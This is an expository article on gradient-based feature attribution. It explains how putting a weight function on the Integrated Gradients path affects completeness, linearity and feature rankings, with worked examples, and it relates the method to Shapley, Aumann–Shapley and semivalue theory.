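# Weighting the Integration Path in Gradient Attribution: What Emphasising the Baseline End or the Input End Changes

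## Integrated Gradients and the path it averages over

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains one output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for the label "dog". It assigns a number to every input feature (every pixel, for an image), and the numbers add up to the difference between the network's outputs on that input and on a neutral reference input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG by applying a rule from economics for dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants.

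Such a set of scores is an attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. They distinguish an attribution from a causal claim, since a score does not by itself establish how the prediction would change under an outside intervention on the feature. They also argue that every attribution rests on choices that users rarely see, including the reference input and the path from it to the input. Another choice is how much weight to give each point on the path, and IG weights all points equally.

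### Gradients, baseline and path

The gradient of the output F with respect to feature i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. In a linear model it equals the feature's coefficient, and analysts commonly multiply the coefficient by the feature's value to measure the feature's contribution. In a deep network the gradient varies between inputs and can be zero even where the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a score based only on that gradient assigns the feature zero, although moving the feature from 0 to 2 raised the output.

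Any claim that a feature raised the output needs a point of comparison, which is the baseline x'. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with zeros. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and gives an output near zero. Other common choices are the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the input.

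IG joins the baseline to the input by a straight line, whose points are x' + α(x − x'). The path position α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the stretches near those two values are the baseline end and the input end. With a black baseline, the line is a series of copies of the photograph that grow steadily brighter. The attribution of feature i is the average gradient along this line, multiplied by the feature's change:

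IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

In the one-feature network above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral on paper, so software replaces it with a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), with k = 1, …, m

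Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system.

### Completeness and the other axioms

Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'). To derive it, let h(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) be the output at path position α. As α grows all features move at once, feature i at the constant rate xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

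dh/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')).

The terms on the right are the quantities that IG integrates, one for each feature. Adding up all the attributions therefore amounts to integrating dh/dα, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus

Σᵢ IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (dh/dα) dα = h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x').

Completeness is a useful check on arithmetic. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives an attribution of 2 for the one-feature network above, which cannot be right because the output rises by only 1.

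The derivation needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. ReLU networks usually meet this condition, but not always. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the line between them has x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives of F don't exist, so the integral is undefined.

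When a finite sum replaces the integral, the sum of the attributions differs from F(x) − F(x'). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical error in the integral of dh/dα, which justifies using it as a measure of accuracy. Captum, Meta's library of explanation methods for PyTorch, returns the gap as "delta" on request. A small gap is necessary but not sufficient for accurate scores, because errors of opposite sign on different features cancel in the total, as Swain and Singhi (2024) observe in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*.

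IG has four other properties that matter for unequal weights:

- Linearity: the attributions for a combined model aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature on which F does not depend receives zero.
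- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) argues for linearity with the example of an ensemble of voting models, where the ensemble's attribution should be the weighted sum of its members' attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only IG satisfies such axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims in 2021 and 2022. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved uniqueness using different sets of axioms, one of which consists of linearity, completeness, dummy and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. Weighting the path unequally therefore means giving up at least one of these four axioms.

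### A weight on each point of the path

Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, make the departure explicit by inserting a non-negative weight function g(α) into the integral:

weighted IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ g(α) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

With g = 1 throughout, this is IG. A g that is large near α = 1 emphasises the input end, and a g that is large near α = 0 emphasises the baseline end. Kamalov and colleagues prove that linearity, symmetry, dummy and implementation invariance all survive. The proofs are short, because g multiplies the gradients of all features at a given position by the same number and depends on nothing but the position. Completeness is the casualty. Repeating the derivation with g inside the integral gives

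Σᵢ weighted IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ g(α) (dh/dα) dα,

which is a weighted total of the output's growth along the path and in general differs from F(x) − F(x'). Take a single feature with F(x) = x², baseline 0 and input 1. The gradient at position α is 2α, and IG gives ∫ 2α dα = 1, the whole change in the output. The weight g = 2α gives ∫ 4α² dα = 4/3, and the weight g = 2(1 − α) gives 2/3.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "weighting" in a different sense. Its weights divide each small change in the output among the features. The shares at each step add up to 1, so the attributions still account for the total change. The function g instead scales the whole change at a given position up or down, without altering how it is divided among the features.

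Before comparing two weight functions, one should normalise them by dividing each by its integral, so that it integrates to 1. In a linear model, the gradient is a constant wᵢ, and the weighted attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫ g(α) dα. Emphasising one part of the path therefore adds no information, and any normalised g returns exactly the IG score. A g with a different integral multiplies every score by that integral. In their experiment on brain scans, Kamalov and colleagues use g(α) = e^α, whose integral is e − 1, or about 1.72, so in a linear model every score would be 72 percent larger in magnitude. This does not affect their heat maps, because they rescale the scores before display and a constant factor does not change the ranking of features. It does affect comparisons of the scores' sums, sizes or variances.

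A result about noise depends on this point. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) studies the weight g(α) = α and models the gradient as a smooth signal plus white noise, which is random error independent from one position to the next. The variance of a feature's score is then proportional to ∫ g(α)² dα. This is 1 for IG and ⅓ for the weight α, and the paper concludes that its method cuts the variance to a third. A simulation that added noise to the gradients of three small functions gave similar ratios, between 0.334 and 0.339.

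The arithmetic is correct, but α integrates to ½, so this weight also halves the score of each feature in a linear model. Normalised to 2α, it has a variance of 4/3, a third more than IG's. Under the white-noise model, IG has the lowest variance of all normalised weightings, because the average of g² over the path is at least the square of the average of g, which is 1 for a normalised weight. Any advantage of an unequal weight must therefore come from the signal, or from noise that is worse on some parts of the path than on others.

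Normalisation does not restore completeness, as the values 4/3 and ⅔ in the example of x² show. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues state that a weighted attribution is complete only if g = 1 throughout, or if the output changes only where g = 1. This condition is too strong for a single model. When F is linear, dh/dα is constant and every normalised g gives attributions that sum to the right total. Setting g = 1 throughout is necessary if completeness must hold for every model.

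### Sampling density

A normalised g has the form of a probability density, so the weighted attribution is the feature's change multiplied by the expected gradient at a random point on the path, drawn from g. This makes it easy to mistake a choice of where to sample the path for a choice of weighting.

Take F(x) = x² again, with baseline 0 and input 1, and cut the line at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The four pieces have widths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which crowds the samples toward the baseline end. Their midpoints are 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8, where the gradients are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. Multiplying each gradient by the width of its piece gives

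0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.27 + 0.64 = 1,

which is the IG value. The plain average of the same four gradients is 0.75. Leaving out the widths has turned the crowding into a weight. If p(α) is the density of the sample points, then with more and more points the plain average approaches ∫ p(α) ∂F/∂x dα, a weighted integral with g = p. The sum with widths approaches the unweighted integral whatever p is.

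Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration, is the case most likely to mislead, because it multiplies gradients at uneven positions by uneven coefficients. It is attractive for its accuracy. The appendix to *A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature* (2026) explains that with K samples the rule is exact for all polynomials up to degree 2K − 1. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that the coefficients sum to 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, which is the interval's length, so they sum to 1 when rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1. For three samples on that interval, the positions are about 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, and the coefficients are 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. The middle gradient has the largest coefficient because it represents the longest stretch of the path, not because the middle is considered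 more important. Captum's code applies such coefficients as step sizes and uses Gauss–Legendre with 50 samples by default. The library's guide, *Integrated Gradients*, describes the rule as the fastest of the five approximations available.

Even with equally spaced samples, the sum converges quickly when the gradient varies smoothly. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a path attribution to simulated populations. The relative error of its midpoint sum fell from 0.004 with 5 samples to about one millionth with 300, in line with the theoretical rate, the inverse square of the number of samples.

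Image classifiers are less smooth, and several groups have placed their samples where the output or the gradient changes fastest. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, show an image for which the classifier's probability has already reached 0.83 at α = 0.25, compared with 0.89 at the input. They divide the path into equal intervals and give each a number of samples proportional to the square root of the change in probability across it. They then run ordinary IG inside each interval and add the results. Each interval keeps its true length, so the method still approximates the IG integral. It reached the same completeness gap as uniform sampling 2.6 to 3.6 times faster.

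Swain and Singhi choose the sample points that minimise an upper bound on the numerical error, estimated once from 200 images. Compared with even spacing, their points reduced the relative completeness gap of IG on the image classifier InceptionV3 from 0.708 to 0.404 with 16 samples, but only from 0.066 to 0.065 with 128. The advantage nearly disappears because both sums converge to the same value, whereas the effect of a true weight would remain with any number of samples.

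They also report gains of up to 20 percent on insertion scores, which measure how quickly the output recovers when one adds features to an empty image in order of attribution. Better numerical accuracy alone can therefore improve a score used to rank attribution methods, so a comparison between a weighted method and IG is hard to interpret if IG ran with few samples. Walker and colleagues combine a true weight, proportional to the growth of the output, with adaptive sampling whose step sizes they correct. They report that the adaptive sampling makes only a minor difference to ordinary IG, so any large change in the attribution map probably comes mainly from the weight.

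### Path speed

Moving along the same line at a varying speed has no effect on the attributions either. Sundararajan and colleagues define a general path method for any smooth curve γ(t) from baseline to input, with t running from 0 to 1:

attributionᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) (dγᵢ/dt) dt

If the curve is the straight line, with position α = φ(t) at time t, where φ increases from 0 to 1, then dγᵢ/dt = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) φ'(t). Substituting α for φ(t) turns φ'(t) dt into dα and gives the IG formula, which does not depend on φ. For example, with F(x) = x² and φ(t) = t², the point moves slowly near the baseline. The gradient at time t is 2t², the speed is 2t, and the integral of their product, 4t³, is 1, as before.

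The speed factor 2t corrects for uneven sample spacing, as the widths did in the sum. Equal steps in t place more samples where movement along the path is slow, and the factor reduces each of those samples' contributions to compensate. Without it, the integral would be ∫ 2t² dt = ⅔. That integral truly weights the path, with a normalised weight g(α) = 1/(2√α) that favours the baseline end.

Changing the route does change the attributions. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ at every point after the start. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at zero until x₂ begins to move. The attributions sum to 1 in both cases, so completeness is not a basis for choosing between the routes.

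## How a weight moves credit between features: a two-feature example

Two features that IG scores equally can swap places when the weight moves from one end of the path to the other. Take the model

F(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂²

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Each feature has its own term, and each term rises from 0 to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 2. The first feature has diminishing returns, with most of its effect coming as it leaves the baseline. The second has increasing returns, and most of its effect comes just before the input.

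At path position α both features equal α. The gradient for x₁ is 2 − 2α, which falls from 2 to 0, and the gradient for x₂ is 2α, which rises from 0 to 2. Both average 1, so IG gives (1, 1). The normalised weight g = 2α, which emphasises the input end, gives

x₁: ∫₀¹ 2α(2 − 2α) dα = 2 − 4/3 = 2/3
x₂: ∫₀¹ 2α · 2α dα = 4/3.

The mirror-image weight g = 2(1 − α) exchanges the two results.

| Weight | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
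|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 (IG) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| g = 2α (input end) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| g = 2(1 − α) (baseline end) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

All three rows have the correct sum, so a completeness check cannot distinguish them. The features in this model do not interact, so returning either one to its baseline lowers the output by exactly 1, whatever the value of the other. This gives an independent answer to compare the rows with, and IG matches it. The 4/3 for x₂ is an average slope over a part of the path where the output rises steeply with x₂, not the amount by which x₂ raised the output.

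### The curvature formula

The example follows from a general rule. Write hᵢ(α) for the gradient of feature i at position α (the subscript distinguishes it from h(α), the output). Let G(α) = ∫₀^α g(s) ds be the share of the weight that lies between the baseline and α. For a normalised g, this share rises from 0 to 1. The difference between the weighted score and the IG score is

weighted IGᵢ − IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (g(α) − 1) hᵢ(α) dα.

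Since g − 1 is the derivative of G(α) − α, integration by parts can shift the derivative onto hᵢ. The boundary terms vanish because G(α) = α at both ends of the path, which leaves

weighted IGᵢ − IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (α − G(α)) hᵢ'(α) dα.

For the weight g = 2α, G(α) = α², so α − G(α) = α(1 − α), which integrates to 1/6 over the path from α = 0 to α = 1. The two gradients in the example change at constant rates of −2 and 2. Multiplying each rate by 1/6 gives the shifts of −1/3 and +1/3 shown in the table.

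The formula now depends only on how the gradient changes along the path, not on its size. Any normalised weight that increases along the path has G(α) ≤ α, so it raises the scores of features whose contribution speeds up along the path and lowers the scores of those whose contribution slows down. A decreasing weight does the opposite. If the weight is concentrated in the middle, α − G(α) is positive on the first half and negative on the second, which favours features whose gradient peaks halfway.

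With g = 2α, the factor α(1 − α) peaks at 0.25 at the midpoint of the path and is less than 0.05 at α = 0.95. A bend of a given size in the output therefore moves the most credit at the midpoint and very little near the input, although the weight is largest there.

By the chain rule, hᵢ' is a sum of second derivatives:

hᵢ'(α) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ) ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The term with j = i is the feature's own curvature, the only term present in the example. The other terms measure interactions, or how much a change in feature j alters the effect of feature i. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) builds its interaction scores, called Integrated Hessians, from the same second derivatives by applying IG to the IG scores. A weight function mixes this information about pairs into the scores of single features.

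When a feature lowers the output, gaining credit means that its score becomes more negative. For example, if the feature lowers the output at an accelerating rate, as in −x², an input-end weight changes its score from −1 to −4/3.

The formula needs a small change for ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that divides a line in such a network's input space into segments on which the gradient is constant. The gradient jumps between segments, so the integral becomes a sum over the jumps, each multiplied by α − G(α) at its position. In the earlier one-feature network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient's only jump is from 1 to 0 at α = ½. With g = 2α, the shift is 2 × ¼ × (−1) = −½, so the score falls from 1 to ½.

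Real networks have many such jumps. For three CIFAR-10 image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 gradients per image to compute IG exactly. They found that approximate scores were off by 24 to 45 percent on average, even with enough samples for the scores to add up to nearly the right total. The weight in the two-feature example changes each score by 33 percent, so numerical error on a poorly sampled path can easily be mistaken for an effect of the weight.

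### Interactions and the degree of a term

The simplest interaction is F = x₁x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both partial derivatives equal α along the path, and IG gives each feature ½. The weight 2α gives each 2/3, and the weight 2(1 − α) gives each 1/3. F has no curvature in either feature alone, so the whole shift comes from the mixed second derivative, which is the same for both. Reweighting an interaction therefore raises or lowers both features' scores by the same amount.

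A feature outside the interaction can fall in the ranking even if its own score stays fixed. In F = x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃, with all three features moving from 0 to 1, IG gives x₃ the highest score, 0.6, and gives x₁ and x₂ 0.5 each. The weight 2α leaves x₃ at 0.6 but raises x₁ and x₂ to 0.67 each, so x₃ ranks last.

Features can also be substitutes, as in the function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which reaches 1 as soon as either feature does. Both gradients are 1 − α. IG again gives each feature ½, but now the input-end weight gives 1/3 and the baseline-end weight 2/3. If an image classifier can recognise a dog from either its face or its body, an input-end weight would tend to give both less credit, since near the input each adds little to the other.

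Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that when F is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2), x₁ receives 100/101 of the output and x₂ receives 1/101. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that evaluates F only with each feature at either its baseline or its input value, gives each feature half.

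Weighting the path multiplies the IG score by a single factor. For a term of degree d (the sum of its exponents), every gradient on the path is proportional to α^(d−1), so the factor is d ∫ g(α) α^(d−1) dα. This equals 2d/(d + 1) for g = 2α and 2/(d + 1) for g = 2(1 − α).

| Degree of the term | Factor for g = 2α | Factor for g = 2(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
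| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 101 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Both weights divide the credit within each term as IG does. Credit moves between features only because the features appear in terms of different degrees. The two weights are also less symmetrical than they look, because the input-end weight can at most double a term's credit, while the baseline-end weight can reduce it to nearly zero.

The factors also apply beyond polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if an attribution method is linear and satisfies a continuity condition, its scores for products of powers determine its scores for every analytic function (one equal to its own Taylor series). Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid are analytic. For these networks, choosing a weight function can be seen as deciding how much the higher-order terms of the model's expansion around the baseline should count. Kamalov and colleagues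 instead describe the choice in terms of stages, with the input end showing "final-stage contributions". Their reading holds only if position on the path is related to how a prediction forms.

### Models for which the weight makes no difference

If hᵢ is constant along the path, its derivative is zero and the weight has no effect, as in the linear models discussed earlier. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in a linear model with a zero baseline, IG also equals gradient × input, the product of each feature's value and the model's gradient with respect to that feature at the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth models, any attribution satisfying completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition equals gradient × input plus a remainder that is zero when the model is linear.

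A model can be far from linear and still have a constant gradient on the path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying the input by any non-negative number multiplies the output by the same number:

F(αx) = αF(x) for all α ≥ 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = α ∂F/∂xᵢ(x). For positive α, the factor cancels, so the gradient is the same at every point on the ray from zero through x. With a zero baseline, the integration path lies on this ray. IG then equals gradient × input, as Hesse and colleagues proved, and so does every normalised weighting of IG.

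ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. Max pooling and average pooling preserve it. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases and compared gradient × input with IG.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with / without biases | Mean relative difference from IG, with / without biases |
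|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% / 78.5% | 79.0% / 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% / 90.3% | 97.8% / 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% / 91.1% | 93.8% / 0.0% |

They attribute the small differences that remain without biases to numerical error in IG. Gradient × input is the extreme case, with all the weight on the input, so the large differences in the ordinary networks show how much the choice of weight can matter there. In these architectures, with a zero baseline, the path weight matters only because of the biases, which set the brightness or contrast at which each unit switches on.

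The function in the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3), can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Every normalised weight gives all the credit to x₁, as IG does. The two features interact strongly, but the kink lies where x₁ = x₂, and the path never crosses it. Finding that several weights agree is therefore no evidence that a model lacks interactions.

The result applies only to logits, because the softmax function that turns them into probabilities is not homogeneous. It also requires the baseline to be zero in the values the network receives. Image software usually subtracts an average colour first, so zero usually represents that colour and a black image is not a zero baseline.

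Functions can also scale by a power of α, so that F(αx) = αᵏF(x). The gradient at αx is then α^(k−1) times the gradient at x, so any weighting of the path multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which keeps their ranking but changes their sum. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) deals with the case k = 2 in a modified block of a language model, whose output is a product of two linear functions. Gradient × input is not complete there, because its scores add up to twice the output by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Halving every score corrects the total.

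Transformers also contain LayerNorm, a layer that rescales its input to a standard spread. Its output does not change when the input is scaled up, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, so it corresponds to k = 0. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that, with a zero baseline and a fixed number of samples, the IG total for this layer approaches zero as the constant shrinks. The output changes only in a tiny stretch beside the baseline, which the samples miss. A weight such as 2α, which is close to zero on that stretch, would discard the change even in an exact integral.

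### The completeness gap

The completeness gap of a weight is the part of the output's change that the weighted scores leave out:

R(g) = F(x) − F(x') − Σᵢ weighted IGᵢ.

Write F'(α) for dh/dα, the rate at which the output grows along the path. The formula for the sum of the weighted scores in the previous section then gives

R(g) = ∫₀¹ (1 − g(α)) F'(α) dα.

A positive gap means the scores add up to too little. For F = x₁x₂ with the weight 2α, the scores sum to 4/3, so the gap is −1/3.

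In the first example the growth rate is (2 − 2α) + 2α = 2 at every position, so the gap is zero for every normalised weight. The strict condition for completeness that Kamalov and colleagues state therefore has nonlinear exceptions as well as linear ones. Completeness holds exactly when the weighted average of the growth rate equals its plain average, which can happen when positive and negative parts of the integral cancel. This depends on the model, the input and the baseline together, so a zero gap on one image does not guarantee a zero gap on the next.

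Applying the curvature formula to the output as a whole gives the direction of the error. With an increasing weight, the scores sum to too much if the output accelerates along the path and to too little if it levels off. Levelling off is common in image classifiers. For the photograph from Bhat and Raychowdhury described earlier, suppose that the probability rose evenly from 0 to 0.83 at α = 0.25 and then evenly to 0.89 at the input. The growth rate is then 3.32 on the first quarter of the path and 0.08 on the rest. The weight 2α gives a sum of

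3.32 × 1/16 + 0.08 × 15/16 ≈ 0.28,

about a third of the true change. The weight 2(1 − α) gives about 1.50, which is more than any probability can rise.

### Rescaling the scores

An obvious repair is to multiply every score by the same number so that the sum comes out right:

rescaled IGᵢ = weighted IGᵢ × (F(x) − F(x')) / Σⱼ weighted IGⱼ.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention this kind of scaling as a way to make other attribution methods complete, but they don't analyse the scaled methods. Scaling by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking of the features, so it doesn't affect insertion and deletion tests. The three fidelity tests in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which include one of each, depend only on this ranking, so such scaling doesn't change how much the weight helps or hurts on them.

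Rescaling the weighted scores to sum to the true change in output breaks linearity. For example, let both features move from 0 to 1, with F₁ = x₁ and F₂ = x₂². Under the weight 2α, the scores are (1, 0) for F₁ and (0, 4/3) for F₂. Rescaling each model separately gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). For the combined model F₁ + F₂, the weighted scores are (1, 4/3). Their sum is 7/3 and the true change is 2, so the factor is 6/7 and the rescaled scores are (6/7, 8/7). The score of x₁ drops from 1 to 6/7 because of the curvature of F₂, which does not depend on x₁.

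Game theorists face the same trade-off with the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power whose values need not add up to the total. According to *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), rescaling the index makes it lose additivity, the game-theoretic counterpart of linearity. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) finds the same loss for a newer family of power measures, so it mainly analyses the version without rescaling.

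A more practical problem arises when the weighted scores nearly cancel. For F = c·x₁ − 3x₂², with both features again moving from 0 to 1, the weight 2α gives scores of c and −4. These sum to c − 4, while the true change is c − 3.

| c | IG | Weighted | Factor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | (4.1, −3) | (4.1, −4) | 11 | (45.1, −44) |
| 3.9 | (3.9, −3) | (3.9, −4) | −9 | (−35.1, 36) |

Changing one coefficient by 5 percent reverses the signs of both rescaled scores and their ranking, although IG and the unscaled weighted scores barely change. At c = 4 the factor is undefined. At c = 3 the output is the same at the baseline and the input, so the factor is zero and rescaling sets both scores to zero despite two large opposing effects. None of this can happen if the output rises all along the path and some of the rise occurs where g is positive, because the factor is then positive and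 finite. The factor can still be large, and would be about 3 for the photograph above.

One can instead divide the gap equally among the features and add the same amount to every score. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses this correction for a network trained to estimate Shapley values. It avoids dividing by a sum that might be close to zero, leaves the ranking unchanged, and preserves linearity because the gap is itself linear in F. However, it violates the dummy property. In an image, for example, pixels on which the model does not depend would receive the same share of the gap as all the others.

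Jethani and colleagues prove that their correction always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, which have the right sum. The same geometric argument applies to weighted scores, with IG in place of the Shapley values. For F₁ + F₂ above, the correction turns (1, 4/3) into (5/6, 7/6), and the distance from the IG scores (1, 1) falls from 0.33 to 0.24. If someone chose the weight to depart from IG, the correction would partly undo that choice.

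## What remains when completeness is given up: the semivalue theorem

Rescaling weighted scores breaks linearity, and adding a constant to each of them breaks the dummy property. The remaining option is to let the scores sum to something other than the change in output. Game theorists studied this option in the 1970s for both the Shapley value and the cost-sharing rule that later became IG. They proved that dropping completeness while keeping the other axioms leaves only the choice of how to weight the numbers between 0 and 1.

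### The Shapley value as an integral

A cooperative game consists of n players and a function v that assigns a worth to every coalition S, with v(∅) = 0. To explain a model, one can treat the features as players. The worth v(S) is then the rise in output above F(x') when the features in S take their input values and the rest stay at baseline. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which the players can join:

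φᵢ = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over the coalitions without i and s is the size of S. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that no other rule satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, which is the game theorists' name for completeness.

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended v to a function f of n numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that each player j joins independently with probability pⱼ. The expected worth of the resulting coalition is

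f(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ_S v(S) × ∏_{j in S} pⱼ × ∏_{j not in S} (1 − pⱼ).

This function is linear in each pⱼ separately, so its derivative with respect to pᵢ is the expected worth with i present minus the expected worth with i absent. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write it out for the case in which every other player joins with the same probability t:

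∂f/∂pᵢ(t, …, t) = Σ_S t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The integral of t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the coefficient in the Shapley value. Averaging the derivative along the diagonal, from the point where nobody joins to the point where everybody does, therefore gives Owen's result:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂pᵢ(t, …, t) dt.

Like IG, this is a uniform average of a gradient along a straight line. However, the gradient here is that of f, which is an average over coalitions of whole features, while IG uses the gradient of the model itself. Robert Aumann and Shapley connected the two in 1974 by extending the theory to infinitely many players.

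### IG as the Aumann–Shapley value

We can divide each feature's change from baseline to input into infinitely many slivers and treat each sliver as a player. A coalition moves each feature from its baseline value toward its input value by the fraction of that feature's slivers in the coalition. If each sliver joins independently with probability t, that fraction is t for every feature, by the law of large numbers. The random coalition therefore always produces x' + t(x − x'), the point at position t on the IG path. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, calls such a coalition a perfect sample. The value of a player is its expected marginal contribution to a perfect sample whose size t is uniform on [0, 1].

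*The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) states the formula for games of the form v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S)), where f has continuous derivatives and each μᵢ measures the size of S in a different way. The coalition S receives

Σᵢ μᵢ(S) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂yᵢ(t, …, t) dt.

To apply this to a model, let μᵢ(S) be the fraction of feature i's slivers that S contains. Let f be the rise in output when each feature j moves a fraction yⱼ of the way from baseline to input. The coalition of all of feature i's slivers has μᵢ = 1 and every other measure equal to 0. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂yᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ, so this coalition receives IGᵢ.

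### The theorem for finite games

Efficiency is a natural requirement for dividing a sum fairly. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979; journal version 1981), Dubey, Neyman and Weber instead wanted to describe "the prospects of playing different roles in a game". Weber gives the same motive in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). A player's prospects are an expectation over situations the player might meet, and the expectations of different players need not add up to the worth of the full coalition.

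Dubey and colleagues call a rule a semivalue if it meets four conditions:

- Linearity, as for IG.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels their scores and changes nothing else.
- Monotonicity: if a larger coalition is never worth less, no player has a negative score.
- Projection: if the worth of every coalition is the sum of its members' separate worths, each player's score is its own worth.

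For finite games, they prove that the semivalues are exactly the rules

ψᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂pᵢ(t, …, t) dξ(t),

where ξ is any probability measure on [0, 1]. It may have a density g(t) or put all its mass on a few points. Different measures give different semivalues.

The theorem depends on an unlimited supply of potential players. With a fixed set of three, a rule could count only the coalitions in which exactly one of the other two players is present. This rule meets all four conditions for games among those three, but no distribution of t produces it, because exactly one of the other two joins at most half the time, when t = ½. With an unlimited supply, adding a player who contributes nothing must leave everyone else's score unchanged, which links the weights for n players to those for n + 1.

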